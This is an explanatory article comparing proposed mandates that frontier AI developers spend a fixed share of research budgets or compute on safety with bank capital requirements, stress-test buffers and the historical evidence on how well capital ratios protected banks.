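# Safety spending mandates for AI developers compared with bank capital requirements

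## Proposals to fix a safety share, and the comparison with banks

A safety share is the fraction of a developer's research budget or computing power that a rule requires it to spend on safety. The proposals concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Such a rule is an input standard, meaning that it sets what a firm must put in, such as money, staff or equipment. Regulators require banks to hold a minimum of capital, which is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and bears losses before depositors and other creditors do. Both rules set a percentage that a firm must meet, so people sometimes explain a safety share by comparing it to a bank capital requirement.

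So far the safety share exists mainly as a recommendation by scientists, a California bill and a few company promises. These differ a good deal in what counts toward the share and in whether anyone could enforce them.

### The one-third recommendation

The best-known proposal is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, which calls on "major tech companies and public funders" to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. The paper first appeared in October 2023 as *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, and *Science* published the revised text in May 2024. Bengio and Hinton helped to found modern machine learning, and their co-authors include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

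The one-third share was a recommendation, not a draft law, and appears in the paper's section on technical research. The section on governance does call for compulsory measures, namely incident reporting, access for outside auditors, powers to license or halt development, and legal liability for foreseeable harm, but it contains no spending share. The October 2023 version made the same distinction. Insurance Journal reported that it said companies and governments ought to allocate the one-third share, while governments "should also mandate" liability.

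Bengio and colleagues list a wide range of uses for the money. These include methods for overseeing AI systems that can produce false but convincing output, research into how models work internally, tests for dangerous capabilities, work on bias, and defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks. A developer could therefore reach a third in several ways, some of which have little to do with losing control of a model.

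The paper offers no calculation to support the fraction, and explains only that a third would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". If a budget covered only safety and capability work, spending a third on safety would leave twice as much for capabilities, so either a good part of the budget goes to neither or "comparable" is used loosely. As evidence of the existing imbalance, Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications deal with safety. Those estimates are evidence of neglect across the field, but a count of papers is a poor guide to what any one company spends.

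### Becker's bill in California

California State Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat, wants to require major AI developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety. His Frontier AI Safety Act would also require them to report those investments publicly and undergo independent verification, according to *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*, which the San Francisco public radio station KALW ran in autumn 2026. The story gave neither the percentage nor its base, which could be money, computing power or staff time.

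The status of the bill is unclear too. KALW reported in its headline that Becker was about to introduce it, but in the text that it had already been introduced. The headline is probably more accurate, because the legislature was not sitting. Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, reported that at a hearing on 27 October Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a package of AI bills "as soon as we are back in session". It is not yet known whether that package will include a safety share. California also released recommendations for AI safety legislation on 18 November. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, picked out safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency response. Spending is not on her list, though the list covers only some of the recommendations.

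The missing base, the total against which the safety share is measured, matters as much as the missing percentage. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. These are scenario numbers, not measurements of a real company. The lab's safety share is 5 percent of all its compute but 9 percent of its research compute (5 parts out of 55). If a one-third rule applied to all compute, safety would have to rise to 33 parts out of 100. If it applied only to research compute, the lab could comply with about 18 parts by holding total research at 55 and cutting capability research to 37. It could also leave capability research at 50, raise safety to 25 and take the extra 20 parts from serving customers.

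Both of the last two choices satisfy the rule exactly, but only the first slows the development of stronger models. Much of Gan's paper deals with whether to take safety compute from customers or from capability research. In its model, which source sacrifices less value depends on how much customers stand to gain once the lab finishes its frontier work. A law that sets only a percentage of research leaves the choice to the company.

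### What companies do without a law

OpenAI made the most explicit voluntary promise. In 2023, as Gan recounts, it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to superintelligence alignment, which is research on getting AI systems to act as their developers intend even when the systems are far more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reported that the company never fulfilled the pledge and, according to its sources, that managers turned down the responsible team's requests for compute. The team did publish experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, but one of the sources said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

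Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would have shrunk relative to the company, because "secured to date" fixes a quantity as of 2023. If a company's compute doubled every year, to take an illustrative rate, a fifth of its 2023 stock would be little more than 1 percent of its 2027 stock. A running share, which Becker seems to have in mind, would not shrink this way.

More recent steps are harder to express as a share. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and said that new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to its compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A 20 percent overhead on a given workload is about 17 percent of the total (20 parts out of 120), which is large by the standards of this debate. But monitoring is part of operating models, so it might earn the company no credit under a rule that counts research.

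Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model, the first and broadest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, published the statement with replies from critics. One of them, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, argued that Anthropic's lobbying contradicts its essays and that people should judge the company by its actions. A delay can be costly and can give safety staff time to work, but a company can delay a model without spending any particular amount on safety in the meantime.

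A regulator could not add these measures together, because OpenAI's 2023 pledge concerned a stock of compute, its monitoring is an overhead on current work, and Anthropic's delay is measured in weeks. Each measure also depends on the company remaining willing to continue it. What happened to the 2023 pledge is probably the best practical argument for a binding share, because the team that was supposed to receive the compute could not appeal to anyone outside the company.

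### Spending as a duty and spending as a trigger

Most AI bills that mention money use it to decide which companies the law covers. Anthropic's framework of June 2026, for example, would apply to models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development, as Quartz reported. Developers it covers would have to test their models, publish summaries of the results, hire an independent evaluator and protect their models against theft, but they could divide their research budgets as they chose. Anthropic has since shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, lists similar duties in that bill: tests, safety plans, public reports, protection for whistleblowers and notice of serious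 incidents.

California already uses a financial threshold in regulating AI developers. SB 53, enacted in 2025, identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them and applies its heavier reporting duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act bases its coverage on "substantial AI research and development investments", according to a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office.

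Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the fullest argument for such triggers. They criticize the older practice of using training compute to decide which models to regulate. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the compute threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. Training compute is also hard to define, because it is unclear whether to count failed runs or the compute used to generate artificial training data. They would rather look at the company as a whole, and they suggest annual spending on AI research or on compute as a test of whether it is large enough to regulate. They deliberately leave open which duties should follow. A safety share could be one of them, but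 they do not propose it.

A spending trigger requires less accounting than a spending duty. For a trigger, companies only have to measure their total AI research spending, and only those near the line need a precise figure. For a duty, every covered company has to divide that total into safety work and everything else each year. A trigger also stops affecting a developer's spending decisions once it has passed the 1-billion-dollar line, whereas a safety share requires some additional safety spending for each further dollar of capability research.

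Some proposals come closer to imposing a duty. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project, a research group, would set a monthly ceiling on risk and minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues prefer incentives for companies to shift resources toward safer work, and only after automated AI research has crossed a danger threshold.

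### The case for the bank comparison

None of these proposals requires a comparison with banks, though the comparison rests on more than the use of percentages in both cases. Bengio and colleagues name financial systems, along with pharmaceuticals and nuclear energy, as a field where government oversight reduces risk, but they do not link their proposed one-third share to bank capital. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite financial services as a sector where American law regulates companies rather than single products, which supports a trigger for regulation more than a required safety share. In the essay he published with Anthropic's framework, Amodei chose cars, airplanes and drugs as the best analogies and the Federal Aviation Administration as the agency to copy.

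A requirement set as a ratio grows with the firm. If a bank must raise 10 dollars from its owners for every 100 dollars it lends, doubling its lending doubles the capital it needs, without a change in the law. A safety share works the same way. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share gives safety work twice as much computing power after half a year. A law that required a fixed sum of money would fall behind almost at once, much as fixed compute thresholds have.

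Outsiders can also check a ratio, at least in part, without understanding the technology. Bank supervisors start from the balance sheet, and AI developers are beginning to produce comparable documents. From one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, Gan calculated that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers. Separating safety research from capability research is harder, and Gan acknowledges that legitimate safety work can advance capability. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". A defender of the comparison can answer that bank accounts also involve judgement, since the value of a loan that the borrower may never repay is an estimate, and that supervisors have learned to audit estimates. Becker's requirement of independent verification would give AI developers a similar auditor.

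Each rule also puts a price on a risky activity. A bank that wants to make another loan has to raise some of the money from its owners, who usually expect a higher return than depositors do. For a developer, let S be safety spending, C all other research spending and σ the required share. The rule S/(S + C) ≥ σ means that S must be at least σ/(1 − σ) times C. For every extra dollar of capability research, the developer must therefore spend 50 cents on safety research if the share is one third, or about 11 cents if it is 10 percent. The rule works like a surcharge on capability research, except that the company keeps the proceeds and spends them on safety. It adds no cost for a company that would have spent that much on safety anyway.

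Bengio and colleagues worry that developers who take time over safety will lose ground to rivals willing to take more risks. A bank that chose to hold more capital than its competitors would have a similar worry about its profits. A surcharge or minimum that applies to every competitor also relieves some of this pressure in both industries, which a voluntary pledge cannot do.

These similarities all concern the form of the rule: how it scales, who can check it, and what it adds to the cost of growth. The rules differ in what happens to the money after the firm complies. A bank's capital stays in the bank and absorbs losses on bad loans before depositors lose anything. A developer spends its safety budget by the end of the year and is left with the results of the research, which may make the next model much safer or hardly safer at all. It is therefore an open question whether a safety share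 does anything for an AI developer that resembles what capital does for a bank.

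## How a bank capital requirement works

A capital requirement sets the minimum share of a bank's funding that must come from its owners. The minimum is higher for banks with riskier assets, and for large American banks it also depends on how much they would lose in a severe recession.

### One bank's balance sheet

Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets. Depositors and other creditors provided $94 billion of the funding, and the owners provided $6 billion.

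| Assets | | Funding | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 20 | Deposits and other debt | 94 |
| Home mortgages | 40 | Equity | 6 |
| Business loans | 40 | | |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

The owners' 6 is the bank's equity. Part of it is money shareholders paid for their shares, and the rest is profit the bank kept instead of paying out. For simplicity, all of it counts here as common equity tier 1 (CET1), the regulators' name for the capital that bears losses first.

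Equity is assets minus debts, so a loss reduces it one for one. A bank with assets of 100 and debts of 94 has equity of 6. If business borrowers default and the bank writes off 3, its assets fall to 97 and its equity to 3. A further loss of 3 would bring equity to zero, and the bank could still just repay everyone. Any losses beyond that fall on its creditors or the insurer of its deposits. If losses totaled 8, for example, the bank would have assets of 92 against debts of 94, leaving a shortfall of 2.

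Regulators compare equity with the size of the bank in two ways. The leverage ratio divides capital by total exposure, which here equals total assets, so the ratio is 6 percent. A government bond counts the same in this ratio as a loan to a struggling restaurant. The CET1 ratio divides common equity by risk-weighted assets, which the bank calculates by multiplying each asset by a weight for its risk and adding up the results. With weights of 0 percent for the government bonds, 50 percent for the mortgages and 100 percent for the business loans, risk-weighted assets are 0 + 20 + 40 = 60, and the CET1 ratio is 6 divided by 60, or 10 percent.

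Moving into assets with higher risk weights lowers the bank's CET1 ratio but not its leverage ratio. If it sells 10 of government bonds and lends the money to businesses, total assets stay at 100 and the leverage ratio stays at 6 percent, but risk-weighted assets rise to 70 and the CET1 ratio falls to 8.6 percent. The CET1 ratio reflects risk only as accurately as the weights do, and banks have exploited weights that are too low.

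After the loss of 3, the CET1 ratio is 5 percent if risk-weighted assets stay at 60. (Writing off business loans would actually reduce them to 57, making the ratio 5.3 percent.) The leverage ratio falls to 3.1 percent, or 3 divided by 97. A loss of 3 percent of assets has roughly halved both ratios. American rules set a minimum of 4.5 percent for the CET1 ratio and 4 percent for the basic leverage ratio, according to the Federal Reserve's *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Introduction* (2026). The example bank would therefore still meet the first minimum but not the second.

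In March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators issued three proposals to revise capital rules, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has since told a congressional committee that she expects to finish the work soon, the Turkish business magazine Capital reports in *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor*. New weights would change the 60 in the example, but not the method of calculating the ratio.

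### Capital is money in use

The common belief that capital is cash a bank has to set aside for bad times is "patently false", according to Admati (2015) in *Missed Opportunity*. Anat Admati, a Stanford economist, and Martin Hellwig have collected mistaken claims about bank regulation since they wrote *The Bankers' New Clothes* together. Their 2013 list had 23 entries, the first being that capital is a reserve "like a rainy day fund" (Naked Capitalism, *Anat Admati the Failure of Financial Regulation*, 2013). By 2024 the list had grown to 44 (Admati and Hellwig, *The Parade of the Bankers’ New Clothes Continues*, 2024).

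In the example, the bank has put all 100 into bonds, mortgages and loans. The owners' 6 is the part of that money the bank does not have to repay, and it is not set aside in a vault or an account. The Niskanen Center's *Capital confusion* compares bank equity to a homeowner's stake in a house. If someone buys a house for 100 with 6 of her own money and a mortgage of 94, her 6 goes into the house along with the lender's 94.

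Cash reserves differ from capital. They are an asset, made up of notes in the vault and the bank's balance at the central bank, and they help the bank meet withdrawals. A bank could keep 30 of its 100 in assets as cash and have equity of only 1. It could then pay out many depositors in a day, but a loss of 2 would leave it insolvent. Even officials may confuse the two terms. In his review of the book, the economist John Cochrane repeats a lunchtime joke that a senior regulator "doesn't know the difference between capital and reserves" (Cochrane (2013), in *The Bankers New Clothes Review*).

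The same mistake appears in discussions of AI regulation, where a proposal for capital requirements on developers may describe banks as placing capital at the central bank in case a risk goes wrong. A rule that locked cash away would differ from a capital requirement and be closer to a bond that a firm posts against future damage.

The difference is clearest when a regulator raises the requirement. Suppose the example bank must raise its CET1 ratio from 10 to 12 percent. With risk-weighted assets of 60, it would need equity of 7.2, up from 6. It can sell new shares for 1.2 and use the money to repay debt, which leaves its assets at 100 and takes no loan away from any borrower. It can also keep profits until they add up to 1.2. Or it can leave equity at 6, sell 10 of its business loans and use the proceeds to repay debt, which reduces risk-weighted assets to 50 and raises the ratio to 12 percent.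 Only this last choice reduces the bank's lending, and the owners may well prefer it because they do not have to put in any money.

### What capital does

Capital protects a bank's creditors after a loss, as in the example. It does so whether the loss comes from bad loans, fraud or a fall in bond prices, even if nobody foresaw the cause. It also helps the bank stay in business, because depositors who expect the owners to bear the loss have less reason to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve's April 2025 proposal, *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement*, cites several studies which conclude that banks with larger buffers are better able to absorb shocks and continue lending.

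Capital can also discourage the owners from taking risks in the first place. Suppose the example bank could make an investment with an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 14, for an average loss of 2. The owners have only 6 at stake and can't be made to pay more, so they would gain 10 or lose 6, for an average gain of 2. If the investment failed, creditors would lose the other 8. If the owners had 20 in the bank, they would bear the whole loss of 14 and lose 2 on average, so they would turn the investment down. They would do the same with any stake above 10.

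At a stake of 6, then, capital absorbs losses, but the owners still want to take this particular gamble. Creditors could stop it by demanding more interest or taking their money elsewhere, but insured depositors have little reason to do either. Law & Liberty's *Simple Banking Rules for a Complex World* describes this as moral hazard, the temptation to take risks whose losses fall on someone else, and traces it to governments that shift the cost of bank failure to taxpayers. Admati and Hellwig want much more capital for this reason. The same essay contrasts an American proposal to require equity of 5 to 6 percent of total assets with the 10 percent that the economist Charles Calomiris suggested.

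#### Is equity too expensive?

Bankers commonly object that equity costs more than debt, so a higher requirement makes loans more expensive or scarcer. A simple calculation appears to support this. Suppose the example bank's assets earn 3 a year on average and it pays creditors 2 percent interest. With 6 from the owners and 94 from creditors, interest is 1.88 and the owners receive 1.12, a return of 18.7 percent. If the owners provided 12 and creditors 88, interest would be 1.76 and the owners would receive 1.24, a return of 10.3 percent.

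The owners' risk falls as well. A loss of 3 is half of a stake of 6 but only a quarter of a stake of 12, so shareholders should accept a lower return. Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed in 1958 that in a simplified world without taxes or bankruptcy costs, the two effects cancel exactly, and a firm's mix of debt and equity does not change its total cost of funding. Relying on the same theorem, Cochrane concludes that banks should have "a lot more equity, a lot less debt".

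In practice, more equity can cost a bank money, because interest payments reduce its tax bill and because deposit insurance and the expectation of a rescue make its debt cheaper than the risk would justify. Supporters of higher capital reply that much of this is a subsidy from taxpayers, so the public gains what the bank loses. This argument is persuasive for taxes and guarantees, but less so for the low interest that customers accept on deposits partly because deposits are convenient for making payments. A bank that replaced many deposits with shares would provide less of that service. The cost of extra capital to society depends largely on how much of the low cost of bank debt comes from convenience and how much from subsidy.

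Raising equity quickly adds a cost. Investors may buy a bank's new shares only at a discount because they suspect its managers know more about its troubles than they do. The discount dilutes existing shareholders' stakes, and the Federal Reserve expects it to be larger when a bank raises equity urgently. This is a good reason to give banks time to build capital from profits, but it does not show that the eventual ratio should be low.

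#### Does capital push banks toward risk?

A capital rule can also make a bank's investments riskier, because the bank looks for higher returns to make up for the capital it must have. Economists call this a search for yield, and it is easiest to see with the leverage ratio. If the example bank were bound by a leverage minimum of 6 percent, every extra 1 of assets would need 0.06 of equity, whether it was a safe government bond or a business loan that pays much more interest, so the bank would have a reason to choose the loan.

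Regulators relaxed the leverage standard for the largest American banks in late 2025. The OCC, which supervises national banks, explains in the final rule that the standard should be a backstop to risk-based requirements, so that it does not often discourage banks from "low-risk, low-return activities". Under a risk-based CET1 requirement of 9 percent, by contrast, the example bank would need another 0.9 of equity if it moved 10 from government bonds into business loans.

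Risk weights only partly answer the objection, because a bank can still choose the riskier assets among those with the same weight. Its managers may want to do so if their bonuses depend on the return on equity, which falls when equity rises, as it did above from 18.7 to 10.3 percent. Admati and Hellwig's side can answer that such a bonus is badly designed, because it rewards a high return regardless of the risk taken to earn it. That is true, but a capital rule alone does not change how a bank pays its managers. On balance, the objection seems to be a reason to combine capital requirements with risk weights and stress tests, and it is only a weak reason to require less capital.

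### From a recession scenario to a requirement

Risk weights reflect how risky each of a bank's assets is in ordinary times. A stress test estimates what would happen to the whole bank in a bad recession. The Federal Reserve first used one in 2009, during the financial crisis, and now publishes results every June for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. Some of these banks take part only every other year.

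The Federal Reserve begins its stress test by writing a hypothetical scenario, which it emphasizes is not a prediction. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10 percent, while house prices fall by 30 percent, commercial property prices by 39 percent and share prices by 58 percent. Interest rates also fall, so the result gives little information about a bank that would suffer if they rose.

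Next, the Federal Reserve feeds the scenario and detailed data from each bank into its own models, which project losses and income over nine quarters. Income matters because banks keep earning interest and fees during a recession. In the 2026 test, the 32 banks had combined projected losses of nearly $708 billion, yet their combined CET1 ratio fell only from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent before recovering to 12.7 percent. The Federal Reserve reports that this 1.6-point fall was smaller than in recent years, partly because projected interest income was higher, even though loan losses grew.

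The lowest ratio is the one that counts, since a bank that fails in the fourth quarter does not survive to recover in the ninth. The Federal Reserve compares it with the 4.5 percent minimum and uses the size of the fall to set each bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital it must have above the minimum in normal times:

stress capital buffer = (starting CET1 ratio − lowest projected CET1 ratio) + planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets

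The dividends are those the bank plans to pay on its common shares over four quarters. If the result is below 2.5 percent, the buffer is 2.5 percent.

Suppose the example bank loses 4.4 on loans in the scenario and earns 2 before its lowest point, for a net loss of 2.4. Its equity falls from 6 to 3.6, and its CET1 ratio falls 4 points, from 10 to 6 percent. It also plans to pay dividends of 0.3, or 0.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Its stress capital buffer is the sum of the two, 4.5 percent. Adding the minimum of 4.5 percent gives a total requirement of 9 percent, or equity of 5.4.

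A bank that entered the recession with exactly 9 percent would lose 4 points, pay out half a point and end at 4.5 percent, just on the minimum. With 10 percent, the example bank has one point to spare. (The formula ignores the leverage ratio, which in this scenario would fall to 3.7 percent, below its own minimum of 4 percent.)

These figures are realistic. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists Capital One and Citizens with a buffer of 4.5 percent and a total requirement of 9 percent each. But buffers range widely, from the permitted minimum of 2.5 percent, which applies to 14 of the 33 banks listed, to 11.5 percent for DB USA, Deutsche Bank's American holding company, whose total requirement is 16 percent. The eight most systemically important American banks must also hold extra capital, called a surcharge, because their failure would do the most damage to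 others. JPMorgan Chase's surcharge is 4.5 percent, which brings its total requirement to 11.5 percent.

#### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve voted to keep banks' 2025 buffer requirements until 2027 while it considered public comments on its stress test models. A worse result in the latest test, in June 2026, would therefore not have raised any bank's buffer.

On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve Board voted 6 to 1 for a lasting change to its stress tests (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will ask for public comment on scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. Averaging begins in 2028 and applies to banks that took part in both tests, according to Newmoney's *Fed*, a Greek news report. The basic formula stays the same, but it will use the average fall in a bank's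 capital ratio across the two tests instead of the latest fall. Planned dividends are not averaged, because a bank can change them after it sees its result.

If the example bank's fall grew from 4 points one year to 6 the next, the old method would raise its requirement from 9 percent to 11. Averaging the two years gives a fall of 5 points and a requirement of 10 percent, which the bank already meets. If the next test also showed a fall of 6 points, the requirement would rise to 11 percent, but the bank would have had another year to prepare.

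The Federal Reserve argued in its proposal that sudden increases in the requirement can lead banks to cut lending or sell assets, and that some banks keep extra capital only because they cannot predict the requirement. Using results from 2019 to 2024, it estimated that averaging results over two years would reduce the year-to-year variation in buffers by about 17 percent. Averaging over three years would reduce it by roughly 40 percent, but the board thought too much of the information would be out of date.

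Some Federal Reserve governors had misgivings about averaging stress test results over even two years. National Mortgage News' *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years* reported that Governor Adriana Kugler voted for the proposal but pointed out that, on average, 18 months would pass between a bank's financial statements and the requirement based on them. Governor Michael Barr voted against the final rules and warned that they would significantly weaken both the test and the banks, according to Newmoney. The Federal Reserve expects little change in the overall amount of capital. Barr and the Federal Reserve can both be right about averaging, because it leaves the long-run level of capital roughly where it was but gives a bank that has just become riskier a requirement that is too low for a year.

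### When a bank falls short

A bank that dips into its buffer can stay open and keep lending, but it faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and some bonuses. Dividends reduce the capital a bank has to absorb losses. Regulators introduced the limits after the crisis of 2007 to 2009, when, according to the Federal Reserve, some banks kept paying dividends and bonuses as their finances got worse.

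The limits tighten in steps, each a quarter of the buffer wide. For the example bank, they start when its ratio falls below 9 percent. Between 9 and about 7.9 percent, it may pay out at most 60 percent of its recent profits. The maximum falls to 40 percent in the next step and 20 percent in the one after, and the bank may pay out nothing once its ratio is down to 5.6 percent. The limits follow from the ratio, so no official has to decide that the bank is in trouble.

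If the bank falls below the minimum itself, American law requires regulators to intervene, under a system called prompt corrective action. Congress introduced it in 1991, after supervisors had let many failing savings banks stay open while their losses grew. Prompt corrective action applies to the insured bank, while the stress capital buffer applies to the holding company that owns it. The example treats the two as one firm.

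A bank counts as undercapitalised if its CET1 ratio is below 4.5 percent or its leverage ratio is below 4 percent. It must then submit a plan to restore its capital and accept limits on its growth. If either ratio is below 3 percent, regulators can also require the bank to sell shares, replace managers or find a buyer. If its tangible equity, which leaves out assets such as goodwill, falls to 2 percent of total assets, regulators must normally put a government-appointed manager in control within 90 days, through receivership or conservatorship.

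| Total loss | Equity left | CET1 ratio | Leverage ratio | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10% | 6% | Nothing |
| 1 | 5 | 8.3% | 5.1% | Payouts of at most 60% of recent profits |
| 3 | 3 | 5% | 3.1% | No payouts; a plan to restore capital, because of the leverage ratio |
| 4.1 | 1.9 | 3.2% | 2% | Normally receivership or conservatorship within 90 days |
| 6 | 0 | 0% | 0% | Owners have lost everything |
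| 8 | −2 | – | – | Creditors or the deposit insurer lose 2 |

The table assumes that risk-weighted assets stay at 60 and that the bank recognises its losses promptly. In that case, regulators take over while the owners still have 1.9 in the bank, which can absorb losses discovered later. But if the accounts show a loss of 3 when the real loss is already 7, the bank only has to write a plan, even though some of its creditors' money is already gone.

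## Where capital ratios have protected banks and where they have not

A capital requirement ensures that a bank starts a bad year with a certain amount of its owners' money, as its accounts measure it, but not that the bank survives the year. Economists who compared capital ratios with what later happened to banks have found better evidence that capital limits the damage from losses than that it prevents losses.

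### Banking crises since 1870

*Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter and colleagues, 2017) provides the longest record, with balance sheets for whole banking systems in 17 advanced economies between 1870 and 2015. Its measure of capital, which is close to the leverage ratio, averaged around 30 percent in the late nineteenth century, fell below 10 percent just after the Second World War and has since stayed between 5 and 10 percent. The paper counts a crisis when significant parts of a country's banking system fail or need a government rescue.

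They then estimated how well the capital ratio in one year predicted the start of a crisis in the next, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for the growth of lending over the previous five years. Over the full period, a capital ratio 2 percentage points higher went with a crisis risk 0.34 points higher, compared with an average risk of about 5 percent a year. If capital prevented crises, a higher ratio would go with a lower risk. Growth in lending predicted crises much better. When loans grew faster by 2 percentage points of GDP a year, crisis risk was 1.6 points higher.

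For the years since 1945, Jordà and colleagues also report how often each model would rank a year before a crisis as riskier than a calm year. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. A model using only lending growth scores 0.74, and adding the capital ratio doesn't change the score. Adding the share of banks' debt that comes from sources other than deposits, such as bonds and loans from other banks, raises it to 0.84. Much of this funding can disappear quickly when lenders become nervous.

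Banks with riskier assets may hold more capital, either by choice or because investors insist on it. That is a more likely explanation for the link between capital and crises than extra capital causing them. Jordà and colleagues tried to remove this effect by controlling for house prices, economic volatility and returns on bank shares. They also used banks' past profits to isolate changes in capital that had nothing to do with risk. This last estimate linked more capital to fewer crises, but so weakly that the result could easily be due to chance. Capital may therefore have a modest preventive effect that 150 years of data are too coarse to detect. The study also concerns whole banking systems, and Jordà and colleagues accept that capital might still protect a single bank from its own bad loans.

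Capital made a clearer difference after a crisis had begun. Jordà and colleagues studied 210 recessions and compared those that occurred within two years of a banking crisis with ordinary ones. Where banks had entered a crisis recession with above-average capital, income per person five years later was about 3 percent lower than after an ordinary recession, compared with about 9 percent lower where banks had entered with below-average capital. In the first two years, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable. Better-capitalised banks resumed lending sooner, which probably explains part of the faster recovery.

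These results make sense if bankers in a boom do not realise how much risk they are taking. In the earlier gamble on gaining 10 or losing 14, owners with 6 at stake accepted and owners with 20 refused. If the owners with 20 wrongly believe that the chance of success is 70 percent instead of 50, they expect to gain 2.8 on average (7 minus 4.2), so they accept too. If the gamble fails, the bank with 20 still has 6 left, while the bank with 6 owes its creditors 8 more than it has. The extra capital did not prevent the mistake, but it kept the bank solvent. Jordà and colleagues favour this explanation, though they say their results are consistent with it and do not prove it.

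### Which ratio mattered in 2008

Many of the banks that governments rescued in the 2007 to 2009 crisis had appeared to meet their minimum capital requirements shortly before it, and some even during it, according to the World Bank's *Bank Capital Regulations*. Either some of what counted as capital could not absorb losses, or the banks' assets were riskier than their risk weights implied. The rules at the time defined capital loosely. Besides Tier 1, which consisted mainly of shareholders' money, they recognised a lower grade called Tier 2, which included certain kinds of debt.

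Demirguc-Kunt, Detragiache and Merrouche (2011), in *Bank Capital*, followed the share prices of 381 banks in 12 countries from 2006 to early 2009 to find out which measure of capital was most informative. They treated the financial crisis as an unexpected shock and tested whether the shares of banks with more capital did better. Before the crisis, capital made little consistent difference. During it, each additional percentage point of Tier 1 capital relative to total assets raised the quarterly share return of large banks (the 91 with assets above $50 billion) by about 0.54 percentage points. When they divided Tier 1 capital by risk-weighted assets instead, the estimate was 0.17 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero. For smaller banks, neither ratio had a clear effect.

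Risk-weighted assets are usually smaller than total assets, so a percentage point of the risk-weighted ratio usually represents less capital than a percentage point of the unweighted one. A fairer comparison is between banks that differ by a typical amount (one standard deviation) on each ratio. The difference in quarterly returns is then about 0.9 percentage points for the unweighted ratio and 0.3 for the risk-weighted one, in a period when large banks' average return was −4.7 percent. The difference was still larger for the unweighted ratio, even though regulators had designed the risk-weighted one to capture risk.

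Share prices are an imperfect test of safety because they reflect what investors expected the owners to lose, including their guesses about which banks a government would rescue and on what terms. Still, the results suggest that investors distrusted the risk weights of large banks. The World Bank article gives two possible reasons: banks could manipulate the weights, or the weights failed to reflect true risk. Regulators have since added a minimum leverage ratio to the international rules. The 2008 evidence is a reason for some caution about the American decision in late 2025 to relax the leverage standard for the largest banks, because the risk-weighted ratio was least informative for those banks.

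### When banks estimate their own risk

The investors' distrust had some basis. In 2007 Germany adopted Basel II, an international standard that let banks choose between two ways of calculating risk weights. Under the standard approach, an ordinary business loan without collateral had a weight of 100 percent, whoever the borrower was. Under the model-based approach, the bank made its own estimate of the chance that the borrower would default within a year, and a lower estimate meant a lower weight and less capital.

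*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the German central bank's register of large loans to study banks that calculated their capital requirements with their own models. Of 1,603 banks, only 45 applied to do this, but they accounted for about half the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so a company might have loans from two of these banks, one already using its model to calculate capital and the other still waiting for approval. Both banks had to estimate the company's chance of default. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent lower, which reduced the capital required for a loan to a typical borrower by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

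The averages for 2008 to 2012 show the same pattern. All the loans in the table come from the 45 banks.

| | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not yet affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, range over the five years | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average risk weight under the model formula | 49% | 59% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

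Banks reported the first group of loans as safer, yet more of them defaulted. They also charged those borrowers more, which suggests that they knew about the risk and left it out of the estimates they gave supervisors. Behn and colleagues estimate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion in capital for these loans, or 76 percent more, if they had calculated it from actual default rates.

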